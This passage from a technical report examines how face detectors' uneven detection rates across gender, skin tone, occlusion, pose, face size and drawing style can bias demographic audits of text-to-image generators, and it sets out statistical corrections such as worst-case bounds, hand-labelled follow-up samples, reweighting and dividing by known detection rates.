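Fine-tuning MTCNN on a gender-balanced subset widened the gender gap in percentage points but reduced the ratio between the detection rates for women and men. At an overlap of 0.6, the original detector found 70.9% of women and 56.2% of men, while the fine-tuned one found 94.9% and 78.1%. The gap therefore grew from 14.7 to 16.8 points, but the ratio fell from 1.26 to 1.21. An audit's error depends on the ratio, so the fine-tuned detector would distort a gender split slightly less. For a generator that draws equal numbers of women and men, the reported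 share of women would fall from 55.8% to 54.8%.

In *FairDeFace*, Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues (2025) used much larger sets of face photos. They were studying tools that hide people's identities and first needed a face detector that wouldn't add its own bias, so they tested five detectors from the DeepFace library on four datasets. The detectors are several years old, but audits still use some of them, such as RetinaFace in Balestrio's audit.

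Instead of reporting each group's detection rate, they compared the groups in pairs. A pair counts as biased at a 10% threshold if one group's detection rate is at least 10% lower than the other's, in relative terms. One of their datasets, Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), has 2,500 photos for each of eight combinations of race and gender, which makes 28 pairs. These are the shares of biased pairs:

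| Detector | 2% threshold | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | 93% | 68% | 46% | 32% | 25% |
| SSD | 100% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
| dlib | 86% | 54% | 14% | 4% | 0% |
| RetinaFace | 96% | 89% | 71% | 61% | 32% |
| MTCNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The study's caption lists the thresholds in the opposite order, but that must be a slip, because any pair that differs by 20% also differs by 2%.)

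MTCNN found nearly every face in all four datasets and had no biased pairs. OpenCV did worst on Black men. dlib also missed more men than women, especially Black and white men. FairFace relies on dlib, but dlib includes more than one detector, so this result may not apply to the neural-network version in FairFace's pipeline.

The large gaps in the RetinaFace and SSD rows probably have little to do with race or gender. On BFW, RetinaFace found only 28% of the faces and SSD found almost none. Both found nearly all the faces in the other three datasets, with no biased pairs. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues blame BFW's image quality. Also, when a detector finds almost no faces, even trivial differences between groups produce large ratios. For instance, detection rates of 1% and 2% count as a 50% gap.

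An audit that looks for whole people, as Girrbach and colleagues' did, needs a different test. Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) built one, *FACET*, from 32,000 photos showing 50,000 people in 52 roles, such as doctor and guitarist. Annotators drew a box around each person and labelled their apparent gender, age group and skin tone (on a ten-step scale). They also recorded lighting and how much of each person was hidden, so researchers can compare light- and dark-skinned people under similar conditions. Detection models performed unevenly across demographic groups, so auditors can't assume that body detection is free of this problem. Gustafson and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models detected lighter-skinned pedestrians better in driving images.

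### Synthetic and altered faces

The evidence closest to an audit of generated images comes from synthetic faces. In 2019, IBM's commercial service missed 16.9% of a set of synthetic Black faces but only 3.8% of the white ones. A competing service, SightEngine, missed almost none. The table gives the percentage of faces that each service missed:

| Service | All | Black | South Asian | Northeast Asian | White | Men | Women |
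|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 8.05% | 16.9% | 7.63% | 3.96% | 3.8% | 11.3% | 2.27% |
| SightEngine | 0.13% | 0% | 0% | 0.53% | 0% | 0.21% | 0% |

The faces came from a generative adversarial network, a type of image generator that predates today's text-to-image models. It was trained on 5,000 celebrity photos for each of the four racial groups, half of men and half of women, and it produced faces of a requested race and gender. On average, the faces that the services missed had darker skin than those they found.

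Poor image quality doesn't seem to explain IBM's gap. Five crowd workers rated 400 faces from the same network, 50 for each combination of race and gender. The scale ran from 0 (no identifiable face) to 5 (indistinguishable from a photograph). The workers found a face in every image, and they rated Black men's faces about as realistic as white men's, with averages of 3.31 and 3.20.

The exact rates are less certain. The IBM figures may be too high, because the same experiment included an automated search for faces that IBM's service would fail on, and it is unclear whether the faces in the table came from that search. The SightEngine figures are consistent with one missed face out of about 750, so its apparent weakness on Northeast Asian faces may reflect a single image. The overall rates also imply that over 60% of the tested faces were men's.

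IBM's service may have changed considerably since 2019. Dooley and colleagues note that IBM, Microsoft and Megvii updated their gender classifiers within a year of an audit that named them. The IBM result shows that a detector can have a large racial gap on synthetic faces that people can easily see, but it isn't an estimate of the gap for any detector in use today.

*FairDeFace* also includes more recent tests of MTCNN on faces altered by seven tools that hide people's identities. Three of the tools replace the face with a synthetic one. MTCNN found nearly all the faces from two of them, CIAGAN and DeepPrivacy2, with no biased pairs. With the third, the older DeepPrivacy, it found 96% overall, but on BFW a quarter of the pairs differed by at least 10%. Better synthetic faces seem to leave less room for a gap, but three tools are too few to establish a trend.

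MTCNN did much worse on images altered with DP-Snow, which replaces a large share of an image's pixels with grey. It still found 90% of the faces, but its detection rates now differed by at least 20% in seven of BFW's 28 pairs of demographic groups. Each group belongs to exactly seven pairs, and the researchers report severe bias against Black men, so MTCNN probably found Black men's faces at least 20% less often than those of every other group.

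These tests all use close-up faces. A modern text-to-image model also generates people at work, in groups and in the background, and none of these studies reports how often detectors find faces from each demographic group in such scenes. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, which used recent generators, doesn't break down its rejection rates by demographic group either.

### Why the results differ

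The studies mostly agree that face detectors perform worse on men than on women. This was true of all four detectors on F2LA, OpenCV and dlib in *FairDeFace*, and IBM's service, and it held in three of the four datasets of damaged photographs. None of these studies explains why. Beards, hats, and differences in how people photograph men and women might play a role.

Studies agree less about race and skin tone, largely because their tests differ in difficulty. A detector that finds 99.9% of all faces can show almost no gap between groups. This is why MTCNN could detect every group equally well on clean photos and still do much worse on Black men after DP-Snow greyed out many of the pixels. Equal detection rates on portraits therefore don't show that a detector will work equally well for all groups in an audit whose images include poorly lit or blurry faces.

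The same detector can also perform very differently in different programs. Fawkes, another tool for hiding identities, uses MTCNN to find faces before altering them. It failed on 16% of the photos in BFW and 51% of those in another dataset, DemogPairs, often on photos of Asian women and Black men. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues attribute these failures to its detector, but when they ran MTCNN through DeepFace on both datasets, it found almost every face. They don't explain the difference, which could come from different confidence thresholds, minimum face sizes or image preparation. An auditor therefore can't rely on a published result for MTCNN unless the audit uses the same version and settings.

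Results also depend on how a study defines a miss. MTCNN scored poorly for men on F2LA because the overlap test penalises tight bounding boxes, whereas *FairDeFace* counted how many faces the detector found.

Lighting could exaggerate or hide a skin-tone gap. If a dataset contains more dimly lit photos of dark-skinned people, a simple comparison of detection rates would make the effect of lighting look like an effect of skin tone. Comparing people within the same lighting category avoids this, as in the figures for bright and dim frames from Casual Conversations. But if an image generator tends to place dark-skinned people in darker scenes, the auditor shouldn't adjust for lighting when estimating how many faces the audit lost, because the faces are missing whatever the cause.

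### How far the measured gaps could move an audit

The table below uses the odds formula to convert these gaps into audit errors. Each row takes two measured detection rates and shows what an audit would report for the group detected less often. The first row assumes that every recorded error was a missed face and that the services detected every face in the clean photos.

| Test | Groups | Detection rates | Reported share if true share is 50% | If true share is 10% |
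|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial services, damaged photos | Darker / lighter skin | 90.3% / 91.5% | 49.7% | 9.9% |
| DSFD on F2LA | Men / women | 93.5% / 99.1% | 48.5% | 9.5% |
| IBM, synthetic faces | Men / women | 88.7% / 97.7% | 47.6% | 9.2% |
| IBM, synthetic faces | Black / white | 83.1% / 96.2% | 46.3% | 8.8% |
| MTCNN on F2LA | Men / women | 72.8% / 85.5% | 46.0% | 8.6% |

None of these gaps would move a balanced result by more than about four points. A shift that small would not overturn Balestrio's finding that 93.7% of Gemini's people looked like women, but it could undermine a claim, based on a result of 48% men, that a generator slightly favours women.

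The *FairDeFace* results allow a similar calculation for dlib, whose worst pair of groups on BFW differed by 15% to 20%. If a generator drew those two groups equally often, an auditor would find that the group dlib missed more often made up only 44.4% to 45.9% of the pair's detected faces.

A detector that misses more men than women makes jobs depicted mostly with men look less stereotyped than they are, and jobs depicted mostly with women look more so. Suppose an audit reports 80% men for engineers and 80% women for nurses, and its detector has the same gender gap as MTCNN on F2LA. The true figures would be about 82% men for engineers and 77% women for nurses.

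The largest ratio of detection rates in the table is 1.17. In the earlier example of 88 nurses, where masks hid most of the missing men, the ratio was 1.7. A difference in how a generator draws men and women can therefore matter much more than the detector's own bias.

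## Hidden faces, head pose, small faces and drawing style

The content of images distorts an audit when the generator draws one group more often than others in the kinds of pictures where the detector often misses faces. There is good evidence from photographs that detectors miss faces that are covered, turned away or far from the camera. There is much less evidence about which groups image generators draw in these ways, because audits rarely record who the rejected images show.

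### Why detectors miss these faces

Face detectors learn from photographs in which people have marked the faces. A modern detector is a neural network that scores each region of a picture by how closely its features resemble those of the marked faces. The dlib library also offers an older kind, which records the direction of the edges in each small patch as a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) and compares the pattern with that of a typical face. With either kind, the audit leaves out any face that scores below the threshold.

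A surgical mask hides the nose, mouth and chin, and goggles hide the eyes. A viewer may still recognise a face from the parts that remain, but a detector may not give it a high score, as with the surgeon who scored 0.35 in the earlier example. A welding mask or a pair of hands may cover so much of the face that the detector has nothing to score.

Turning the head also hides features. In profile, one eye is out of sight and the nose is at the edge of the face. If the person is facing directly away, the picture contains no face, so even a perfect face detector would return nothing. An auditor who wants to count that person has to look for bodies instead.

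Distant faces contain few pixels, and the detector reduces them further. Kim and Jung (2026) explain in *Weave Mamba Fusion* that a detector's neural network shrinks its internal map of the picture in stages. A face only a few pixels wide can end up as a single point on that map, which is hard to distinguish from the background. The network then has to rely on the surroundings, such as a pair of shoulders.

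Some programs also shrink the image before detecting faces. Suppose a generator draws a nurse standing at the full height of a 1,024-pixel image. An adult's head is roughly an eighth of their height, so hers is about 128 pixels tall. If the program reduces the image to 640 pixels, her head is 80 pixels tall and her face is smaller. According to *Real-Time Facial Expression Emoji Masking with Convolutional Neural Networks and Homography* (2020), HOG detectors perform poorly on faces smaller than 80 by 80 pixels. FairFace's standard pipeline uses dlib's neural-network detector, which may not have the same limit, but an auditor who chooses the HOG version for speed could miss the faces of many full-length figures.

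The number of faces found can depend heavily on the detector. In *Group Emotion Recognition Using Machine Learning* (2019), MTCNN returned 1,309 faces from a set of photographs, while dlib's HOG detector returned 963. The researchers decided to run dlib first and use MTCNN only when dlib found no face. This recovers some images, but if dlib finds only some of the faces in a group picture, the rest remain undetected. *Real-Time Face and Landmark Localization for Eyeblink Detection* (2020) also reports low recall for a HOG detector on photographs with uncontrolled poses and lighting, and the highest recall for a neural network.

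Lowering the threshold recovers some difficult faces but also adds false detections. MTCNN was not designed for blurry, covered or full-profile faces, so the *Watchlist Challenge* (2024) lowered all three of MTCNN's thresholds to 0.2. The detector then found most of the faces, but it also returned many false ones.

### Scores for small, covered and turned faces

The standard test of difficult faces is *WIDER FACE* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2015), a collection of 32,203 photographs with 393,703 marked faces. The photographs come from 60 kinds of event, such as parades and traffic, and the labels record each face's size, occlusion (how much of the face is hidden) and pose. Half of the faces are 10 to 50 pixels tall.

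They tested four detectors of the time. The scores below are average precision, which combines the share of faces a detector finds with the share of its detections that are faces, across all thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100%.

| Faces | Definition | Best score in 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Over 300 pixels tall | Over 80% |
| Medium | 50–300 pixels | About 70% |
| Small | 10–50 pixels | At most 12% |
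| Partly covered | 1–30% of the face hidden | 26.5% |
| Heavily covered | Over 30% hidden | 14.4% |
| Atypical pose | Tilted or nodding by over 30 degrees, or turned by over 90 | Recall below 20% |

The size and pose rows cover only unobstructed faces, so small size alone was enough to make these detectors fail. A surgical mask hides far more than 30% of the face, so a masked surgeon falls in the category with the second-lowest score. The pose categories are less informative about ordinary portraits because a face in full profile still counts as typical.

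Detectors have improved enormously since then. Recent studies usually report WIDER FACE scores for three difficulty levels, which Yang and colleagues based on how often a general-purpose object finder located the faces. In 2015, every detector scored below 30% on the hard level. Here are some of the scores that Kim and Jung compiled in 2026:

| Detector | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinaFace | 97.0% | 96.3% | 93.4% |
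| RetinaFace | 96.7% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| DSFD | 96.6% | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| RetinaFace Lite | 91.4% | 89.2% | 82.5% |
| MTCNN | 85.1% | 82.0% | 60.7% |

An audit of busy scenes would probably miss far more faces with MTCNN than with RetinaFace. The small version of RetinaFace also scores nine points lower on hard images than the full version. These figures come from running each detector on several resized copies of every picture and merging the results, so an auditor who runs the detector once per image may get worse results.

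The three levels combine small, covered and turned faces, so an auditor can't tell from the current scores how well RetinaFace detects masked faces. The scores also can't go into the odds formula, because average precision isn't a detection rate. Yang and colleagues marked only recognisable faces, so even a score of 100% would give no information about people seen from behind.

The ranking of detectors can also change with the type of picture. *Evaluation of Human and Machine Face Detection* (2021) tested detectors on images of people with distinctive appearances. MTCNN was 77% accurate, while RetinaFace and dlib were 65% accurate. MTCNN also did far better than RetinaFace on the close-up photographs in Balanced Faces in the Wild. A high WIDER FACE score is therefore a reason to try a detector, but the auditor still has to check the detector on the generator's images.

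WIDER FACE also shows how much detection can vary between occupations. Yang and colleagues tested two detectors, both as supplied and after retraining on WIDER FACE, and reported separate scores for each kind of event, using faces more than 30 pixels tall. All four versions scored lower on pictures of surgeons (59–64%) than on pictures of waiters (72–84%). Masks are a likely reason, though surgeons also tend to look down. Modern detectors would score higher on both, but an audit will probably still miss a larger share of surgeons than of waiters.

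### Why these benchmarks rarely separate content from group

Difficult images are often removed from tests of demographic bias. For *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled perceived ethnicity and sex in 16,256 of the WIDER FACE images. They first removed every image containing a face with the highest level of occlusion or blur, or a face that took up less than 0.15% of the picture. In a 1,024-pixel square image, a face at that threshold is about 40 pixels wide.

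Their reason was that they didn't know how difficult images were distributed among the groups. If most of the pictures of Asian people happened to be blurry, for instance, a detector would appear to be biased against Asian faces when the real cause was blur. Removing the most difficult images reduces this risk. The detector they trained still performed notably worse on Black people's faces, which is harder to blame on masks or distance. (White people appear in 71% of the dataset's images, and one person did all the labelling.)

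Auditors need to know how often each group's faces are hidden in photographs, but Moussi and colleagues removed many of the images that could have shown this. Their approach is still a reasonable way to study a detector.

### Hands over faces in the emotion audit

*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, the audit of emotion prompts, has the most detailed figures on faces lost from generated images. The researchers gave all eight generators the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a [emotion] person, front-facing", using six emotions and a neutral version with no emotion word. They replaced every image without a detected face and kept 1,000 faces for each of the 56 combinations of generator and prompt.

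The table gives the percentage of images rejected. It leaves out happiness and surprise, for which no generator exceeded 0.2%.

| Generator | Fearful | Angry | Sad | Disgusted | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | 29.1% | 3.0% | 8.4% | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 20.7% | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-Image | 5.6% | 3.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | 2.7% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
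| FLUX-Schnell | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Kolors | 0.1% | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Proteus | 0.0% | 5.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Across all seven conditions, the detector rejected only about 2% of the images, but images of fearful people from Wan2.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 made up 45% of the rejections. The overall failure rate can therefore be low even when a few parts of an audit lose a fifth or more of their images.

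Adding a single adjective to the prompt made several generators hide people's faces behind their hands, even though the prompt asked for a front-facing portrait. For Wan2.1, adding "fearful" raised the detector's rejection rate from 1.8% to 29.1%. The smaller size of Wan2.1's images (832 by 480 pixels, compared with 1,024 by 1,024 for the other generators) can't be the main cause, because the detector rejected none of its happy or surprised faces.

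Hands over the face don't explain every rejection. The audit's text states that fear had the highest rejection rate for all eight generators, but the published rates show this for only four. Anger had the highest rate for Proteus, Kolors and SANA, and tied with fear for FLUX. The researchers don't explain the rejections for anger, but their examples of rejected images include distorted and unrealistic faces as well as covered ones, so some generators may have drawn angry faces badly.

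The audit shows that content can cause heavy losses, but it doesn't give these rates by demographic group, so it is unclear whether those losses changed the reported percentages.

### Drawings, paintings and black-and-white pictures

Detectors have trouble with drawings because they are trained mostly on photographs. *Bringing Cartoons to Life* (2018) notes that cartoon faces often lack the symmetry, natural skin tones and normal outlines that standard detectors expect. An artist may also draw the eyes as dots or leave out the nose. People recognise such faces easily because they are used to drawings, but a detector's training photographs may include nothing similar.

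Researchers have built separate datasets for this reason. *Cartoon Face Recognition* (2019) introduced iCartoonFace, with 389,678 images of 5,013 cartoon characters, and proposed a training method that combines cartoon and human faces. An earlier collection contains 8,927 cartoon faces of 100 celebrities. The survey *Recent Advances in Object Detection* (2018) cites a detector that reached an F-measure of 84% on that collection (this score combines the share of faces found with the share of detections that are correct). The detector may score lower on simpler drawings, because cartoons of celebrities have to remain recognisable.

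More recently, *Archival Faces* (2025) compared many publicly available detectors, most of them tuned on WIDER FACE, on scans of historical documents. None scored above 0.25 in mean average precision for the boxes around faces, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best score for locating points such as the eyes was 0.47. The box scores are very poor for detectors that do well on modern photographs, but they don't mean that the detectors missed three-quarters of the faces, since the measure also penalises boxes that don't closely match the annotators'.

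None of these datasets consists of pictures from text-to-image generators, so an auditor can't use them to estimate how many generated illustrations a detector will miss. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* says that dlib's detector rejects non-photorealistic images, which is probably true of many drawings but unlikely to be true of all. For example, some of Ding and colleagues' clip-art receptionists must have passed their program's face check, because these images changed the look of the composite portrait.

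A detector that finds faces in only some drawings makes the audit's sample harder to describe. If it rejected every drawing, the audit would cover only photographs. If it accepts realistic paintings but rejects simple cartoons, the audit covers photographs plus whichever drawings look most like them.

Black-and-white photographs should cause fewer detection failures than drawings, because removing colour leaves the shape of the face and most of its edges intact. The *Archival Faces* scores don't contradict this, since scanned documents can differ from modern photographs in many other ways, such as print quality and damage. Removing colour probably affects the classifier more than the detector. DeepFace, for example, has had trouble classifying race in greyscale images even after detecting the face.

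### Why results for photographs may not apply to illustrations

A generator may learn different associations from photographs and drawings. If its training data contained news photographs of mostly male scientists and children's illustrations with equal numbers of male and female scientists, its photographs of scientists could be mostly male while its drawings were balanced. An auditor who measured only the photographs would miss this difference.

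Suppose a prompt produces 70 photographs, of 28 women and 42 men, and 30 illustrations, of 20 women and 10 men. Women are 48% of the people. If the detector finds every photographed face but only one in five illustrated faces, for both women and men, it returns 32 women and 44 men, and the audit reports 42% women. If it finds none of the illustrated faces, the audit reports 40%. Detection rates are the same for women and men within each style, so the error arises because the detector misses more faces in illustrations, where women are a larger share of the people.

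Even when a detector finds an illustrated face, FairFace may misclassify it. FairFace was trained to classify gender, race and age from photographs, and its accuracy on photographs is weak evidence of its accuracy on a character with blue skin or eyes that fill half the face. For some drawings, even a human viewer couldn't assign a race. An audit that covers several styles should therefore check accuracy separately for each style, and report results for each before combining them.

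Many auditors avoid the problem by asking for photographs. The evidence suggests that this works well for simple portraits. Balestrio's prompts included the word "photorealistic", and the detector found a face in all 3,200 images. In the emotion audit, which used the same word, every generator's rejection rate for the neutral prompt was 1.8% or lower.

The wording is less effective with more complicated prompts. The seven-tool comparison asked for "a photo of one real person", yet FairFace left about 10% of the images unlabelled. The comparison's prompts covered activities, objects and places as well as professions, and some of its generators were older, so the difference isn't due to wording alone. But a word like "real" controls only the style, so the person in the image can still be facing away or have their face hidden.

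Asking for photographs also narrows the target population, as asking for portraits does. This is fine if the auditor wants to know about photographs, but the results may not apply if a company plans to use the generator for cartoon mascots or textbook illustrations.

### Which groups are likely to disappear

Each possible link between content and group has two parts: the generator must draw the content more often for one group, and the detector must miss faces in it. The evidence for the two parts is uneven:

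| Content | Tied to a group? | Do detectors miss it? |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and helmets in male-typed jobs | Plausible but unmeasured | Yes, in tests of covered faces in photographs |
| Veils that cover the face | Very likely, but unmeasured in generated images | Probably, judging by other covered faces |
| Hands over the face | Tied to fear prompts, not measured by group | Yes, on generated images |
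| Smaller faces for women | Reported for image search, not for generators | Yes, on photographs |
| Newborns in clinical scenes | Yes, by definition | Yes, on photographs, for some detectors |
| Drawings in place of photographs | Observed for "receptionist", only plausible for nationalities | Often, but not always |

Images of welders, surgeons and firefighters may have more hidden faces than images of receptionists or teachers. If the first group is mostly men, the pooled share of men will be too low, as it was for prompts A and B. A generator may also hide men's and women's faces at different rates within a job, perhaps by drawing male firefighters in breathing masks at a fire and female ones smiling beside the engine. None of the audits discussed here measured whether this happens.

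Veils could have a stronger effect. In photographs, nearly everyone wearing a niqab, which leaves only the eyes visible, is a woman. If a prompt that names a country produces 50 men and 50 women, 20 of the women wear a niqab, and the detector misses only those 20, the audit reports 37.5% women. A headscarf that leaves the face uncovered should have much less effect. How often generators draw either garment for a given nationality probably varies with the generator and the wording of the prompt.

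Generators might also draw women's faces smaller than men's, as in the image-search results that Yamani and Baslyman describe. The smaller size would make women's faces harder to detect, whereas in most tests detectors miss men's faces more often. The two effects could partly cancel, and their relative strength may depend on whether the prompt produces close-ups or full-length figures.

In images of newborns, content and age are unavoidably linked. *InfantFace* (2026) tested three general-purpose detectors on images from neonatal research, counting a detection as correct if its box overlapped the annotator's by at least half. MTCNN's average precision was 0.54 on these images and 0.98 on VGGFace2, a standard set of face photographs. DSFD's was 0.85 and 0.99. Differences in how annotators draw boxes may explain part of the drop, since MTCNN scored only 0.77 on celebrity portraits in the same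 study. Still, in images generated from prompts such as "a midwife at work", a detector could easily find the midwife and miss the baby, and the audit would then understate the share of people in the youngest age band.

Style may depend on the occupation or nationality in the prompt. Ding and colleagues first got mostly clip-art from the prompt "receptionist", a stereotypically female job. A pipeline that rejected clip-art would therefore lose many images from a prompt that probably produces mostly women. A generator might likewise produce paintings, vintage photographs or distant figures in traditional dress for some nationalities. These links are plausible, but the evidence here doesn't measure them.

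An existing method could measure such links. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* checked the FairFace classifier's labels on 4,000 images for each emotion, generated with prompts that specified the person's gender, race and age. The same design could measure how often the detector misses each group. If it failed on 30% of the images requested as fearful women and 10% of those requested as fearful men, the difference would show that women's faces go undetected more often in images of fear. An auditor could make the same comparison with "a female welder" and "a male welder". The results would only approximate the failure rates for the plain prompt "a welder", because a generator may draw a woman differently when the prompt asks for one.

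## Bounding and correcting the estimate

An auditor whose software missed some faces can still publish a defensible figure. The remedies range from worst-case bounds, which assume nothing about the undetected people, to fallback software, which estimates their demographics. Stronger assumptions make the result more precise but less credible. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls this the law of decreasing credibility.

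### Worst-case bounds

Suppose a generator returns 1,000 images for prompts that ask for one person. The detector finds a face in 700 of them, and the classifier labels 560 of those faces male, so the estimate from detected faces alone is 80% men. The true share must be between 56% (560 of 1,000), if the other 300 images all show women, and 86% (860 of 1,000), if they all show men.

In symbols, if $x$ is the share of men among the missing people, the overall share is

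$$0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3x = 0.56 + 0.3x$$

The auditor knows every number here except $x$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The width of the bounds therefore equals the share of images lost, here 30 percentage points. The bounds still hold if some of the 300 images are empty, because leaving out empty images only moves the result closer to 80%.

Generating more images barely narrows the range because, as Manski points out, a larger sample also contains more missing data. Allowing for chance variation widens the range for 1,000 images to about 53–88%. With 100,000 images and the same detection rate, it would still be about 56–86%.

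Even bounds this wide can settle some questions. Here they prove that the generator draws more men than women, whatever the gender of the missing people. They don't prove that at least 75% of the people are men, which is true only if men make up at least 63% of the missing people. Readers can judge how likely that is. Still, the width of such bounds has discouraged people from using them. According to Manski, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey suggested a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, but Cochran later judged the resulting values too large to be useful.

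The bounds are narrower when a smaller share of images is lost. In the seven-tool comparison, the annotators rejected 749 of 6,000 images, and 72.6% of the rest showed men. If each rejected image is counted as one person, men made up between 63.5% and 76.0% of the total.

Bounds are least useful for small groups. If a group makes up 3% of the detected faces and the detector misses 10% of people, the group's true share could be anything from 2.7% to 12.7%. An auditor couldn't tell whether that share is above or below a 5% benchmark.

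The midpoint, which is 71% in the main example, assumes that half of the missing people are men. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) offers some support for reporting it. The paper bounds the fairness of classifiers by combining datasets that each lack some of the necessary information. In its tests, the bounds consistently contained the true value, and the average over all the possibilities came close to it. But those tests involved few variables, and nothing guarantees the same result for images.

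The auditor can narrow the bounds by asking why each image is missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a study of HIV prevalence in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless data collection and others possibly for reasons related to HIV status. If 100 of the 300 missing images were lost to file corruption, they should resemble the whole set, so the auditor can leave them out. The bounds are then 560/900 to 760/900, or 62% to 84%. This wouldn't work for images blocked by a generator's content filter, because the filter might block one group more often than another.

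Worst-case bounds fail if the labels on the detected faces are wrong. With up to 35 errors among the 700 labels, the range grows to 52.5–89.5%. The bounds also fail if the auditor doesn't know how many people the detector missed. A street scene with one detected face might contain 20 other people, so the auditor must count the people in group scenes before calculating bounds.

### Hand-labelling a sample of the failures

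The auditor can look at some of the missing images instead of allowing for every possibility. Survey statisticians developed this method for people who don't return questionnaires. Hansen and Hurwitz, in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted in part in 2004), proposed sending a cheap mail survey first and then interviewing a random sample of those who didn't reply. The US Census Bureau uses a version of this for the American Community Survey. According to NORC, a survey research organisation, the bureau tries mail, then telephone, then selects a subsample of the households that still haven't responded.

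Suppose the auditor picks 60 of the 300 undetected images at random, and viewers see a man in 24, a woman in 24 and nobody in 12. Each of the 60 stands for five images, so the 300 contain an estimated 120 men, 120 women and 60 empty scenes. The estimated share of men is

$$\frac{560 + 120}{700 + 240} = \frac{680}{940} = 72.3\%$$

To calculate the uncertainty, the auditor has to allow for both stages of sampling, and for the fact that the number of people is itself an estimate. One way is to give each image a score. With $R = 0.723$, a man scores $1 - R = 0.277$, a woman scores $-R = -0.723$, and an empty image scores 0. The detected images have an average score of 0.077 and a variance of 0.16. The hand-labelled images have an average of −0.179 and a variance of 0.208. The two-stage formula that Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable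 Missing Outcomes*, use for experiments then gives the variance of the overall average score:

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.16}{1000} + \frac{0.3^2 \times 0.208}{60} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3 \times (0.077 + 0.179)^2}{1000} = 0.00044$$

The square root is 0.021. Dividing by 0.94, the share of images that show a person, gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore 72.3% plus or minus 4.4 points, or about 68% to 77%. This interval is less than a third as wide as the worst-case bounds and excludes the detected-only figure of 80%.

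The middle term, which comes from the 60 hand labels, accounts for about 70% of the variance. Labelling all 300 images by hand would cut the margin to 2.9 points. But the 60 labels are already a good use of the labellers' time. If the auditor had spread them over all 1,000 images and ignored the software's labels, the margin would have been almost 12 points.

The sample of failures has to be random. If the files are sorted by prompt and the auditor labels the first 60 failures, they may all come from a single prompt, such as the one for welders, and the result may not apply to the others.

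Viewers must also be able to judge the people they see. Suppose they can't tell the gender of ten of the 48 people, and the other 38 are 19 men and 19 women. Those ten represent 50 people. Coppock and colleagues suggest applying worst-case bounds only to these remaining gaps. Here the bounds are 655/940 and 705/940, or 69.7% and 75.0%, before accounting for sampling error. If the audit describes only people whose gender a viewer can judge, it excludes those 50 people and the estimate is 655/890, or 73.6%.

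Coppock and colleagues also offer a compromise between these treatments. The analyst assumes that some fraction of the cases still missing take the most extreme value, while the rest resemble the cases that the follow-up resolved. If that fraction is one half, the range is 71.0% to 73.7%. An auditor can raise the fraction until a conclusion no longer holds, and report the fraction at which that happens.

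A third condition is that both stages measure the same thing, which Coppock and colleagues call outcome stability. They might not in this example, because a classifier labelled the detected faces while people labelled the rest. FairFace misclassifies women as men more often than it misclassifies men as women, so the 560 "men" may include some figures whom viewers would see as women. The auditor can check this by having people label a random sample of the detected faces too.

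### Reweighting by prompt, generator or style

Reweighting does not require labelling people by hand. The auditor sorts the images into cells by prompt, generator or drawing style, and gives each detected face a weight equal to the number of people in its cell divided by the number of faces detected there. Each cell then counts in proportion to the number of people in it, even if the detector missed many of their faces.

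In the earlier two-prompt example, each of the 600 faces detected for prompt A gets a weight of 1,000/600, or 1.67, so the 540 men among them count as 900. Prompt B lost no faces, so its 300 men still count as 300. That makes 1,200 men among 2,000 people, which restores the correct figure of 60%.

The same method works for style. In the earlier example of 70 photographs and 30 illustrations, the detector found only six of the illustrated faces, four of them women's. Giving each of those six faces a weight of five restores the correct 48% share of women. But the six faces then count so heavily that the 76 detected faces give only about as much precision as 45 equally weighted ones. The auditor also needs to know the style of every image, including those where the detector found no face.

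Reweighting assumes that the labels are missing at random within each cell, so it can't correct the earlier welder example. Doubling the weights of the 30 detected men and 20 detected women gives 60 men and 40 women, so the estimate is still 40% women instead of 20%.

Copying each missing label from a random detected face in the same cell relies on the same assumption and gives the same result on average. The US Current Population Survey fills in missing incomes this way. *Inference with Imputed Data* observes that the survey's documentation offers no evidence that the copied values are distributed like the missing ones.

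More elaborate methods combine weights with a model that predicts the missing labels. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses this approach to evaluate prediction models when the true outcomes are known for only some cases. The estimate can still be accurate if either the weights or the model is wrong. But the approach still requires the missing labels to depend only on recorded features, so it couldn't recover the labels of the masked welders.

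Manski considers the missing-at-random assumption rarely credible for data that researchers merely observe. An auditor can't test it with the detected faces alone, but can with a follow-up sample. In the example of 1,000 images, 80% of the missing people would be men under the assumption, if the images all belong to one cell. The follow-up found 24 men among 48 people, or 50%, with a margin of error of about 14 points. The auditor should therefore reject the assumption and use the follow-up estimate.

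### Dividing by known detection rates

If the auditor knows how often the detector finds each group, the odds formula can run backwards. Suppose a detector returns 990 faces, of which 540 are women's (54.5%) and 450 are men's. If it finds 90% of women and 75% of men, the images contain

$$\frac{540}{0.90} = 600 \text{ women and } \frac{450}{0.75} = 600 \text{ men}$$

The corrected share of women is 50%.

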